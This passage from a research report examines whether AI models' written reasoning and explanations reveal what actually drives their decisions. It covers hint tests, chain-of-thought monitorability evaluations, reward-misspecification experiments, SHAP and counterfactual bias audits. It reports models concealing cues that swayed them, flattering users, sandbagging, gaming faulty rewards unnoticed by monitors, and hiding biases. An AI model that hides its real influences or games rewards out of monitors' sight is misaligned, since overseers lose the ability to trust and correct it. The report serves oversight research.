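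Passages in which the model backtracks or expresses a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted considerably, which is some evidence that these passages reflect real uncertainty. Results were inconsistent on whether the passage and the shift occurred at the same point.

An agent's choice of action may also come before its written reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, and it sometimes succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the model's activations towards the opposite choice, the decision flipped in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision. At the high end of that range, a crash agent's log could contain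 an equally fluent reason for opening the police report or for ignoring it.

Experiments that delete steps give more favourable results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing a step from the working of OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer 74 to 88 per cent of the time on five of six tasks. On the sixth, medical questions, the answer changed only 24 per cent of the time, although the model had answered all of the questions correctly. The paper suggests that this is because the medical working was concise and had fewer separable steps. Removing a step changed DeepSeek-R1's answer more than 90 per cent of the time on school mathematics, 83 to 84 per cent on sorting news articles and 40 per cent on judging the tone of film reviews. Some answers may have changed because deletion damages the text, leaving something the model would not have written. Still, the low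 figures are a reason for caution about relying on written working in medical or claims files, where much of the task is reading.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought mentions a known influence by adding one to the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that favours one option, such as a remark that an expert prefers B. If the answer switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. An insurer could run the same test by adding a note to the crash file saying that a senior adjuster thinks 80 per cent is right.

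Young (2026) recounts the early results in *Lie to Me*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues in the prompt often changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length alone was not evidence that a model had disclosed the hint's influence.

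Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Models mentioned hints least often when the hint was an answer they had supposedly given earlier (35.5 per cent) or the user's own opinion (53.9 per cent), both of which could easily appear in a claims file.

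A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most things. Either way, an insurer that keeps only the agent's closing note would lose most of the evidence.

These percentages depend on how the responses are classified and on the kind of hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that for hints from the user, two classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. In a study Young cites, which used 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. The low rate for helpful hints is hard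 to interpret, though, because a model may reach the right answer on a second attempt without using the hint.

The same problem applies to individual cases in general. Suppose the crash agent assesses one claim 30 times without the adjuster's note and says 80 per cent in 12 of them, then does so 30 times with the note and says 80 per cent in 21. The note seems to account for about nine of those 21 decisions, but nobody can tell which nine. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) argues formally that observed runs cannot generally settle whether a particular outcome would have occurred without the cue, because that question is about something that did not happen.

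### OpenAI's thirteen evaluations

An overseer may not need a model's written reasoning to be fully faithful. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication and skips the step 2 × 2 = 4. The written reasoning is incomplete, but anyone who can multiply can still follow it. The researchers prefer to measure monitorability, meaning how well an observer can predict a property of the model's behaviour from what the observer can see. Monitorability can be poor because the text lacks the relevant information or the observer cannot understand it.

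The largest set of tests for this comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published that December. It has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, some of which let the model use tools. The observer, or monitor, is another language model. The tests are of three kinds:

- Intervention tests make a controlled change, such as planting a hint, and check whether the monitor can find evidence of it in the reasoning.
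- Process tests use problems that have only a few possible solutions, for example a proof that needs one of certain theorems. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that a program can check independently, such as whether a coding model cheated to earn its reward. The monitor has to predict this from the reasoning or the actions.

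The score, called g-mean², is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 90 per cent of cheating and clears 80 per cent of honest runs scores 0.72. One that flags every run scores 0, and one that flags half the runs at random scores 0.25.

Intervention tests need a correction, because some runs would have had the same outcome without the hint. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out the full formula:

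$$\min\left(1, \frac{f}{R}\right) \times \sqrt{\text{TNR}_1 \cdot \text{TNR}_0}, \qquad R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the rates of the outcome with and without the hint, and $f$ is the share of hinted runs with that outcome that the monitor flags. $\text{TNR}_1$ is the share of hinted runs without the outcome that it does not flag, and $\text{TNR}_0$ is the share of unhinted runs that it does not flag. In the crash example, $p_1$ is 0.7 and $p_0$ is 0.4, so $R$ is about 0.43, or nine runs out of 21. A monitor that flags six of the 21 gets two-thirds of the credit. If both true negative rates are 0.9, it scores 0.6. A monitor that flagged any nine of the 21 would get full credit on the first part, because the formula depends on how many runs the monitor flags and not on whether they are the right ones, for the reason given in *Learning to Be Monitored*.

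OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. This is the best evidence that written reasoning contains information that a log of actions does not. Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. More capable monitors did better, and extra time to reason helped monitors more when they could read the chain of thought.

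The clearest failure was on Scruples, a dataset in which people describe something they did and others judge whether they were in the wrong. The test measures whether a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning that the model changed its verdict to please the user, and the scores were very low. This is probably the test most similar to deciding who is to blame for a crash. A model can support either verdict with sensible remarks about the facts, so its written reasoning need not show why it chose one over the other.

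Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, generally made it easier to monitor, especially when it had done little reasoning at first. Most of the improvement came from the new chain of thought, since giving the monitor only the model's reply helped less. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. An insurer could ask follow-up questions only about disputed claims, to avoid paying for extra reasoning on the rest.

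### Two training runs and a correction

OpenAI also checked whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning less informative. In two of its large training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. OpenAI describes this as only two data points and does not rule out a decline with much more training.

Guan and colleagues later traced an apparent decline in one test to noise. The test hinted that the model should give wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the monitor's score dropped late in one run. By then, the hint had almost stopped affecting the model, so many apparent cases of sandbagging were ordinary mistakes, and the monitor lost points for not finding a reason that did not exist.

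They fixed this by dividing the 30 runs under each condition into groups of 18 and 12. They used the larger group to decide whether the hint has a clear effect on a problem and the smaller one to calculate the score, so a chance result in the larger group cannot inflate the score. From about step 600, fewer than 10 per cent of the problems qualified, which is too few to report. The correction removes the evidence of a decline on this test, but it also leaves the later steps unmeasured.

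Newer models give more cause for concern. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter responses cannot fully explain the decrease. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify the cause. But the reassuring results of December 2025 are for models that are now several generations old.

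### The monitorability tax

A larger network does more computation for each token, so it may need to write down less of its reasoning. To measure this, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how monitorable the models were when they performed equally well.

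A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. Using that extra power on the larger model would have given slightly better results with less informative written reasoning. OpenAI calls this sacrifice the monitorability tax.

Suppose a large model uses 2 units of computing power per token and solves a set of problems with 1,000 tokens each, or 2,000 units per problem. A small model uses 0.5 units per token and needs 8,000 tokens per problem to do as well, or 4,000 units. The small model uses twice as much computing power for the same performance and produces eight times as much text to inspect. With 4,000 units per problem, the large model could write 2,000 tokens and solve a few more problems, so the tax for choosing the small model is the loss of those few problems.

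This trade-off between performance and transparency was measured in the kind of model this report covers, so it is more relevant to agents than the comparisons of small classifiers. But the measurement is limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend. It tested capability on problems similar to those in training and did not consider how long a user would wait for the longer response. A claims agent does different work, and the trade-off there could be larger or smaller.

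Each test covers a single property, and many properties have no test. The situations may be unrealistic, and models may suspect they are being tested. As models misbehave less often, there are fewer cases to detect. OpenAI can then test for harmless properties instead, but nobody knows how well those results predict a monitor's performance on real failures.

OpenAI released most of the datasets and the scoring code in April 2026, so other developers can now run many of the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used them to compare its model with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size that shows its full chain of thought. It found the two about equal on the process tests.

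### Better models are not always easier to read

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026) looked more closely at the early rise that OpenAI saw. They trained two small models (1.5 and 4 billion weights) on different kinds of problem and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. The table gives the average gain in g-mean² on science, coding and some general questions. The last column uses the best score in the first 300 steps as the baseline.

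| Training problems | Gain in first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, and its size depended on the training data. Problems that require a model to obey detailed instructions helped most, and they also helped when added at the end. The larger model's best score was 0.542 after training on the other three kinds of problems and 0.639 after a further stage of instruction problems.

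As the models got better at the tasks, they tended to become easier to monitor in some subjects and harder to monitor in others, and the pattern differed between the two models. In the 4-billion-weight model, for example, monitorability on mathematics tended to fall as mathematical ability rose.

Xiong and colleagues link the score gains mainly to a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to a stronger effect of the reasoning on the answer. A model could therefore score higher because it mentions planted hints more reliably, even if its reasoning affects its answers no more than before. They also found lower scores on harder test problems, which seems to conflict with the idea that hard tasks make reasoning more faithful. Hard problems may force a model to use its written reasoning without making that reasoning easy to understand.

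### When the reward and the request differ

Developers cannot check everything they want from a model, so they sometimes reward the wrong thing. Yan and Hewitt did this deliberately with three open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, training one version of each on a correct reward and another on a faulty one. Both versions received the same prompts, so a monitor could not succeed just by spotting a planted cue in the text. The scores below use the intervention formula, with the faulty reward in place of the hint.

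| Task | What the faulty reward favoured | Faulty behaviour after training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Compare two equally good responses | Preferring the one from Google's Gemini | 93 to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Solve a programming problem | Passing some tests and failing others | 59 to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

The monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the faulty responses on average. On the first task, models reasoned mainly about staying within the prompt's length limit, but wrote up to three times that length, in line with the reward. Something similar could happen to a claims agent whose developers rewarded it for closing files quickly. It might reason sensibly about the traffic rules while its figures drifted towards those that drivers were least likely to contest.

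These rewards were wrong nearly all the time, which is more often than a developer would normally allow, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it happens. It does not contradict OpenAI's two stable training runs, because those did not isolate the effect of faulty rewards.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They showed a language model high-reward and low-reward examples from training and asked it to guess what the reward favoured. They tested several guesses in an untrained model's prompt, kept the one that raised its reward most, and included it in the prompts during training. Monitorability rose by an average of 42 percentage points on one score and 24 on another. One model now wrote that it should prefer the response labelled as Gemini's, regardless of its content. The reward is still faulty, but a person reading the model's reasoning has a chance of noticing.

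### Training for informative reasoning

Developers could also train for monitorability directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for making its own output easier to predict. For a prompt $x$, the model produces $n$ pairs of a chain of thought $z_i$ and an output $o_i$. Let $P_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to output $o_i$ after the prompt and chain of thought $z_k$. Each pair earns

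$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\log\frac{P_{ii}}{\bar{P}_i}, \qquad \bar{P}_i = \frac{P_{i1} + P_{i2} + \dots + P_{in}}{n}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose the crash agent writes four chains of thought. After the first, it gives "80 per cent" a probability of 0.9, and after each of the others it would give the same output 0.3. The average is 0.45, so the first is twice as informative as the average and earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69, before the division by length. If all four made "80 per cent" equally likely, each would earn nothing for it, however thoughtful it sounded.

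The model might increase this reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning. To discourage that, a second term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. The training also concentrates on the least informative texts, so that the model cannot succeed by improving texts that are already good.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which made its written reasoning less complete. A language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage and clarity, and the average on GPQA-Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56 per cent of this loss, or less than 0.2 points, and kept 80 per cent of the saving in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 per cent of the loss.

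A second experiment had a larger effect. It used a 7-billion-weight coding model whose reasoning almost never revealed that its programs would fail hidden tests. A monitor caught 1.4 per cent of the failing programs before the training and 37.4 per cent after it, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Extra length didn't explain the improvement, because rewarding the model only for writing more, until its texts were about as long as those produced after the training, brought detection to 3.9 per cent. Even with the training, the monitor missed most of the failing programs.

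Anwar and colleagues point out that the score can improve either because the model describes the same behaviour more openly or because it changes its behaviour to something easier to describe. An insurer that wanted to learn why an existing agent favoured some drivers would need the first kind of improvement, because the second would change the behaviour the insurer was trying to understand.

### Sentences that read as important

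Even an informative chain of thought may not show which of its sentences mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) describe two steps that read much alike, both from one model's solution to a geometry problem. The first suggests there may be an error in how the problem was set up, and the second suggests the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The first step had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent.

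To measure this, Du and colleagues restarted the model 50 times from each step and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The importance of step $a$ after the text $s$ is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the chance of reaching that answer before the step and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance after it. They called a step consequential if they could be 95 per cent sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2 per cent of steps qualified.

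They then asked language models to find these steps from the text alone. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, beat guessing but scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise would allow. Training a model for the task helped, mostly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. In wrong responses, 55 to 60 per cent of the steps that the trained models ranked in the top 0.5 per cent were consequential, close to the attainable maximum. In correct responses, 8 to 16 per cent were, compared with an attainable maximum of 72 per cent. Wrong responses may be easier partly because the decisive step is often the last one, where the model simply states its answer.

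Du and colleagues used the method on 100 examples from Scruples, with and without a cue suggesting that the person was not in the wrong. The share of responses containing a consequential step was 58 per cent without the cue and 15 per cent with it. When the cue was present, the model agreed with it 95 per cent of the time. In most of those responses, no sentence changed the likely verdict by much, including any sentence that mentioned the cue. A mention is therefore useful evidence that the cue was present, but the reasoning around it may not have affected the verdict, a possibility that the usual hint test misses.

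A reasoning step can be necessary even if its measured importance is zero. If a model reliably solves a sum, every restart leads to the right answer because the model writes the missing steps again. Each step then scores zero, even though the model needed some version of it. When Du and colleagues switched on the model's longer style of reasoning, the share of responses that were likely to be correct from the first step rose from 24 to 61 per cent. They describe this as problems being effectively solved before the response begins, which seems too strong because the restarted model can still do all its reasoning. Their result shows that the model will dependably reach the answer, whereas the forced answers that Boppana and colleagues collected show whether it could already give one.

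Most of this evidence comes from small models and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. If it also applies to claims, a lawyer who picks out the sentence about giving way to explain a correct decision would often pick the wrong one. To find the right sentence by restarting the agent 50 times from each step, a 100-step chain of thought would need 5,000 runs.

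## What can be learned by changing the text a model is given?

Anyone who can send text to a model can change the text and see whether the answer changes. This test requires no weights, activations or written reasoning, so an insurer can run it even on a closed model. Planting a hint is one such test. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats a phrase's visible influence on the answer as a proxy for its effect inside the network. Researchers measure that influence by hiding words, changing a fact such as a patient's sex, or fitting a simpler model to many of the answers.

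### Dividing a decision among phrases

The best-known way to score the parts of an input is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. It gives each feature of an input, such as a phrase or a column in a table, a number for its share in one prediction. The number is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's profit among its members. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) writes the share of feature $i$ as

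$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where $M$ is the set of all $m$ features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction expected when the model has only the features in $S$. The last bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the group. The fraction sets the weights so that the result is the average contribution of $i$ over every order in which the features could appear.

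Suppose the insurer splits the crash statement into three phrases, "turning left", "did not see the motorcycle" and "I am so sorry", and asks the agent for the driver's liability with every combination of them. These scores are invented:

| Phrases shown | Liability |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Turning left | 56% |
| Did not see | 53% |
| Sorry | 56% |
| Turning left, did not see | 74% |
| Turning left, sorry | 62% |
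| Did not see, sorry | 59% |
| All three | 80% |

With three features, the weight is 1/3 when the group is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two. The share of "turning left" is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(56-50) + \tfrac{1}{6}(74-53) + \tfrac{1}{6}(62-56) + \tfrac{1}{3}(80-59) = 13.5$$

The same calculation gives 10.5 points to "did not see" and 6 to "sorry". The three shares add up to 30, the difference between 80 and 50. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) lists this as one of four properties, and only the Shapley value has all four. The others are that a feature that never changes anything gets zero, that interchangeable features get equal shares, and that when two games are added together, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. These properties don't guarantee that the division answers the insurer's question.

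### When phrases depend on each other

In the example, "turning left" adds 6 points by itself and "did not see" adds 3, but together they add 24. The formula splits the extra 15 equally between them, and the final scores don't show that it has done so. A second model that adds 13.5 points for turning left, 10.5 for not seeing and 6 for an apology, whatever else the statement contains, would have identical SHAP scores for this statement. But if the driver left out the phrase about not seeing the motorcycle, the first model would give 62 per cent and the second 69.5.

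The effect of one word often depends on others, as with "not", so some methods also score combinations of features. *SPEX* (2025) reports that earlier methods of this kind could handle only about 20 features, and presents one that can handle about 1,000. The new method assumes that only a few combinations matter much. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that combinations that matter usually contain smaller combinations that also matter, and used this to speed up the search. Their method hides random sets of words, records the model's outputs, fits boosted trees to those outputs and reads the important combinations from the trees. The trees are a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the language model, here only on altered versions of one text.

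Butler and colleagues measured how well the result predicted the model's output when they hid other sets of words. Across film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images, it did about 15 to 25 per cent better than a method that scored each feature separately. The researchers also cite earlier tests in which SHAP scores predicted such outputs worse than a constant guess. SHAP isn't designed to minimise this prediction error, but those tests are a good reason not to add up SHAP scores to predict the output when some words are missing.

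Hiding words damages the text, as deleting steps from a chain of thought does. If an analyst picks each set of words to hide at random, a typical version is missing about half its words, unlike any statement a driver would submit.

### The cost on long documents

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains that, with $n$ features, each feature's score averages over $2^{n-1}$ groups of the others. An exact calculation therefore takes eight model calls for three phrases and more than a million for twenty. In practice, software samples some of the groups, which gives an approximate answer.

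These methods still require many calls to the model. SPEX needs about 20,000 to find combinations of up to five features among 100. ProxySPEX needs roughly a tenth as many for equally faithful results. Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ calls for $n$ features, or between 4,096 and 16,384 for a 256-word review. By the same rule, a 10,000-word medical file would need at least 266,000. An analyst can avoid most of these calls by scoring whole sentences or paragraphs, but then cannot tell which words in them mattered. With an agent, each call might be a complete run with its own searches and tool use.

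### Changing one fact

An insurer worried about discrimination can test for it more directly by changing the driver's nationality wherever it appears and comparing the answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example with two invented applicants for a nursing job. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the applicants' sexes but kept their ages, skills and personalities the same, it still preferred the woman 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never sex.

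To do this systematically, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, such as the applicants' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept altered or removed. They collected 50 responses to each version. The causal effect of concept $C$ in question $x$ is

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

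where $c$ is the concept's original value, $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternatives and $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the share of responses choosing each answer. $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two such sets of shares are, and is zero if they are the same. If an edit moved a two-way choice from 40–60 to 60–40, the effect would be about 0.08. Fifty responses give a noisy estimate, so the researchers used a statistical model that pools information from similar concepts in other questions.

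They then counted how often the explanations implied that each concept had mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the causal effects, and is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their real influence. The table gives the scores for 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 90 per cent credible intervals in brackets.

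| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model had the highest score in both columns, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models confidently. All three models are also several generations old.

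One medical question describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses food, and asks how to manage her condition in the long term. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32). Claude's explanations never mentioned it, but they always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor who relied on those explanations to check the answer would look at her vital signs rather than her mental state, which influenced the answer more.

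The single score can mislead. In a question about a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale, each of the three concepts had an effect of only 0.03 on Claude, so there was almost nothing for its explanations to report. Claude still scored 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00. The score also doesn't show which influences go unmentioned. GPT-3.5 scored best overall, but Matton and colleagues found that its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did.

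Other evidence points the opposite way on model size. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserted random adjectives and adverbs into common-sense questions. They compared how often 75 models mentioned the words that changed their answers with how often they mentioned the words that did not. Without this comparison, a model could appear faithful simply by repeating the whole question. Larger models within a family were more faithful, as were models that did better on the tasks. But calling a building "greyish" moved one 72-billion-parameter model from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in another, and its explanation left the word out. Siegel and colleagues caution that a model has little reason to hide anything in questions like these, whereas the bias questions do give it a reason. This may explain why the two studies disagree.

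### Would a paraphrase have done the same?

Models sometimes react to trivial rewording, so a model that changes its answer when "he" is changed to "she" may not be responding to the patient's sex. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1 per cent of the time. Because the two rates are so close, the first is weak evidence of sex bias.

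A control paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit it is compared with. On one question about whether patients could look after themselves at home, a small Llama model changed 6 per cent of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5 per cent of the tokens, and 14 per cent when a paraphrase altered 60 per cent. Yang and colleagues therefore used paraphrases about as extensive as the edits when they repeated an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' sex and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect larger than the paraphrase's. All five were on the smaller of two models and involved the same edit, which added exclamations and words like "really". Asking the same question repeatedly to measure random variation was an inadequate control, because 12 of the 14 effects that passed that check failed the comparison with a paraphrase.

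The stricter test can still find bias. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Making the subject female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40 per cent. The model usually gave its answer such a high probability that this shift rarely changed the answer, so counting changed answers would have made the bias look negligible. Measuring the shift requires access to the model's probabilities, which many providers withhold.

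A negative result here does not prove that a model ignores sex. The medical samples were small, and some paraphrases may have altered the meaning, which would make the threshold for a positive result too high. The effects of 0.03 or 0.04 in *Walk the Talk?* may be no larger than those a paraphrase would cause. The nursing example is harder to dismiss because the swap reversed which applicant the model preferred.

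### Searching for reasons that go unmentioned

An auditor who tests only sex and nationality will miss anything else that affects the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for these other factors. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes concepts that might matter. Other models then write versions of each application with the concept strengthened or removed, and the system compares the decisions. It reports a concept if it shifts decisions in a consistent direction and the model making the decisions cites it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

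The researchers applied this method to seven models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Most of the effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. For example, adding a sentence about religion to loan applications led Claude Sonnet 4 to approve applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The model cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where its decision changed, and in one pair it called the same debt-to-income ratio a serious concern in the first version and acceptable in the second. Every effect of sex favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. The search also found influences that a standard audit might not test for, such as formal writing in loan applications.

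The test looks for shifts in a consistent direction, so random sensitivity to wording is less of a problem because it should push about as many decisions one way as the other. An edit could still introduce another change that consistently affects decisions. A quality check removed 42 per cent of the proposed concepts for reasons like this, and some flawed edits probably got through. To see what the search would miss, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain concepts. The search found 34 of the 40 planted biases. "Bias" here means only a systematic shift, and the auditor has to decide whether a shift is unfair.

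### What "nothing else" means

It can be unclear what an edit should leave unchanged. An auditor who changes a job applicant from male to female could keep the work history the same or adjust it to match the average differences between men's and women's careers. Keeping it the same tests whether the model reacts to sex itself, while adjusting it also includes the indirect effects of sex on the rest of the application.

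*LIBERTy* (2026) tested explanation methods against the second standard. Toker, Calderon and colleagues wrote rules for how facts about a person influence each other, then had GPT-4o turn the facts into CVs, medical forum posts and interviews with nurses. Since they knew the rules, they could change one fact, work out the consequences and generate the matching text. An explanation method then had to rank the changes by their effect on a model's prediction, without seeing the changed texts.

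The best method finds a similar text in which the fact is different, rather than editing the original, much as an insurer might look for a nearly identical claim from a driver of another nationality. It put a pair of changes in the right order about 74 per cent of the time. Asking a language model to rewrite the text scored only 49 per cent, although earlier research with human-written edits had favoured that approach. The texts are synthetic, so the ranking of methods might differ on real files.

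Toker and colleagues also suggest that safety training made GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic facts. Their CV results fit this, but in the nurse interviews race affected GPT-4o more than it affected any of the other four models. An insurer should not assume that a model unaffected by race in one task will be unaffected in another.

### Two studies of credit risk

SHAP scores can also be used to check the reasons a model gives. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked three small language models to predict whether borrowers would repay, using 21 facts about each loan from the lender LendingClub. They gave the models no examples to learn from, and compared them with LightGBM, a conventional boosted-tree program trained on most of the roughly 396,000 loans. LightGBM rated a repaid loan above a defaulted one 73 per cent of the time, and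 the language models did so 61 to 67 per cent of the time.

The language models and LightGBM gave weight to many of the same facts, including income and the lender's own risk grade. But loan length, one of LightGBM's most important inputs, had almost no influence on the language models. A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's estimate of repayment but lowered the language models' estimates. Most bankers would expect it to lower them, so the language models are not necessarily wrong where they disagree with LightGBM. LightGBM may have taken most of the risk information from the grade, which would change what the interest rate adds.

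In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to four language models and three tasks: predicting company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. They asked each model whether a given fact would raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference. Averaged over the tasks, the models' answers matched the SHAP scores 25 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Also asking for a short justification slightly improved every model's average. The language models' rankings of the facts had little or no relation to LightGBM's.

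These figures are weaker evidence of unfaithful explanations than they seem. The question about each fact did not refer to a particular case, so the model's answer was about lending in general rather than an explanation of a decision. Some of the models could barely do the tasks, and two of the four did worse than chance on licences. The SHAP scores are also uncertain, because the method fills in "missing" facts with values from other cases, so it can create an implausible loan with a top grade and a very high interest rate. AlMarri and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of cases could change the scores.

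The studies help estimate how many model calls such explanations need. Explaining each loan case took about 440 calls, even with sampling and only 21 features. Explaining 250 cases for each combination of model and task took roughly 1.32 million calls in total.

### Fitting a formula to a model's answers

A surrogate can also describe a model's behaviour over a whole task. *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory* (Zhao and Abdi, 2026) applies a formula from economics to four commercial models that labelled online comments as hate speech or not. The formula comes from rational inattention theory, which describes a person who earns a reward $r$ for a correct decision but pays a cost $\lambda$ for each unit of information, and so does not study everything.

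The researchers distorted the comments at 11 levels, from no changes to a change in every word, by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting characters. At each level, they used 400 comments, half of them hateful. The formula has two stages. Distortion hides the hateful content with probability $q = \alpha p^\beta$, where $p$ is the share of words distorted. The model then labels what remains, and its chance of being right is

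$$P_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-q}{2}(P_1 + P_2) + \frac{q}{2}$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are its chances of correctly labelling text that now looks harmless and text that still looks hateful. Both depend only on $q$ and $r/\lambda$. Zhao and Abdi set $r$ to 1 and estimated a separate $\lambda$ for each model, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shared by all four. This gave information costs of 0.56 for GPT-3.5, 0.63 for GPT-5.2, 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.85 for Gemini 2.0.

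The aim is to let an operator whose filter becomes less accurate tell whether users are disguising their comments better or the model itself has changed. In a larger experiment with 1,000 comments, each model's $\lambda$ varied fairly little between three mixtures of distortions, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ varied more, which is consistent with the theory.

But $\lambda$ is less of an explanation than its name implies. On undistorted text, the formula reduces to

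$$P_{\text{correct}} = \frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{1+e^{1/\lambda}}$$

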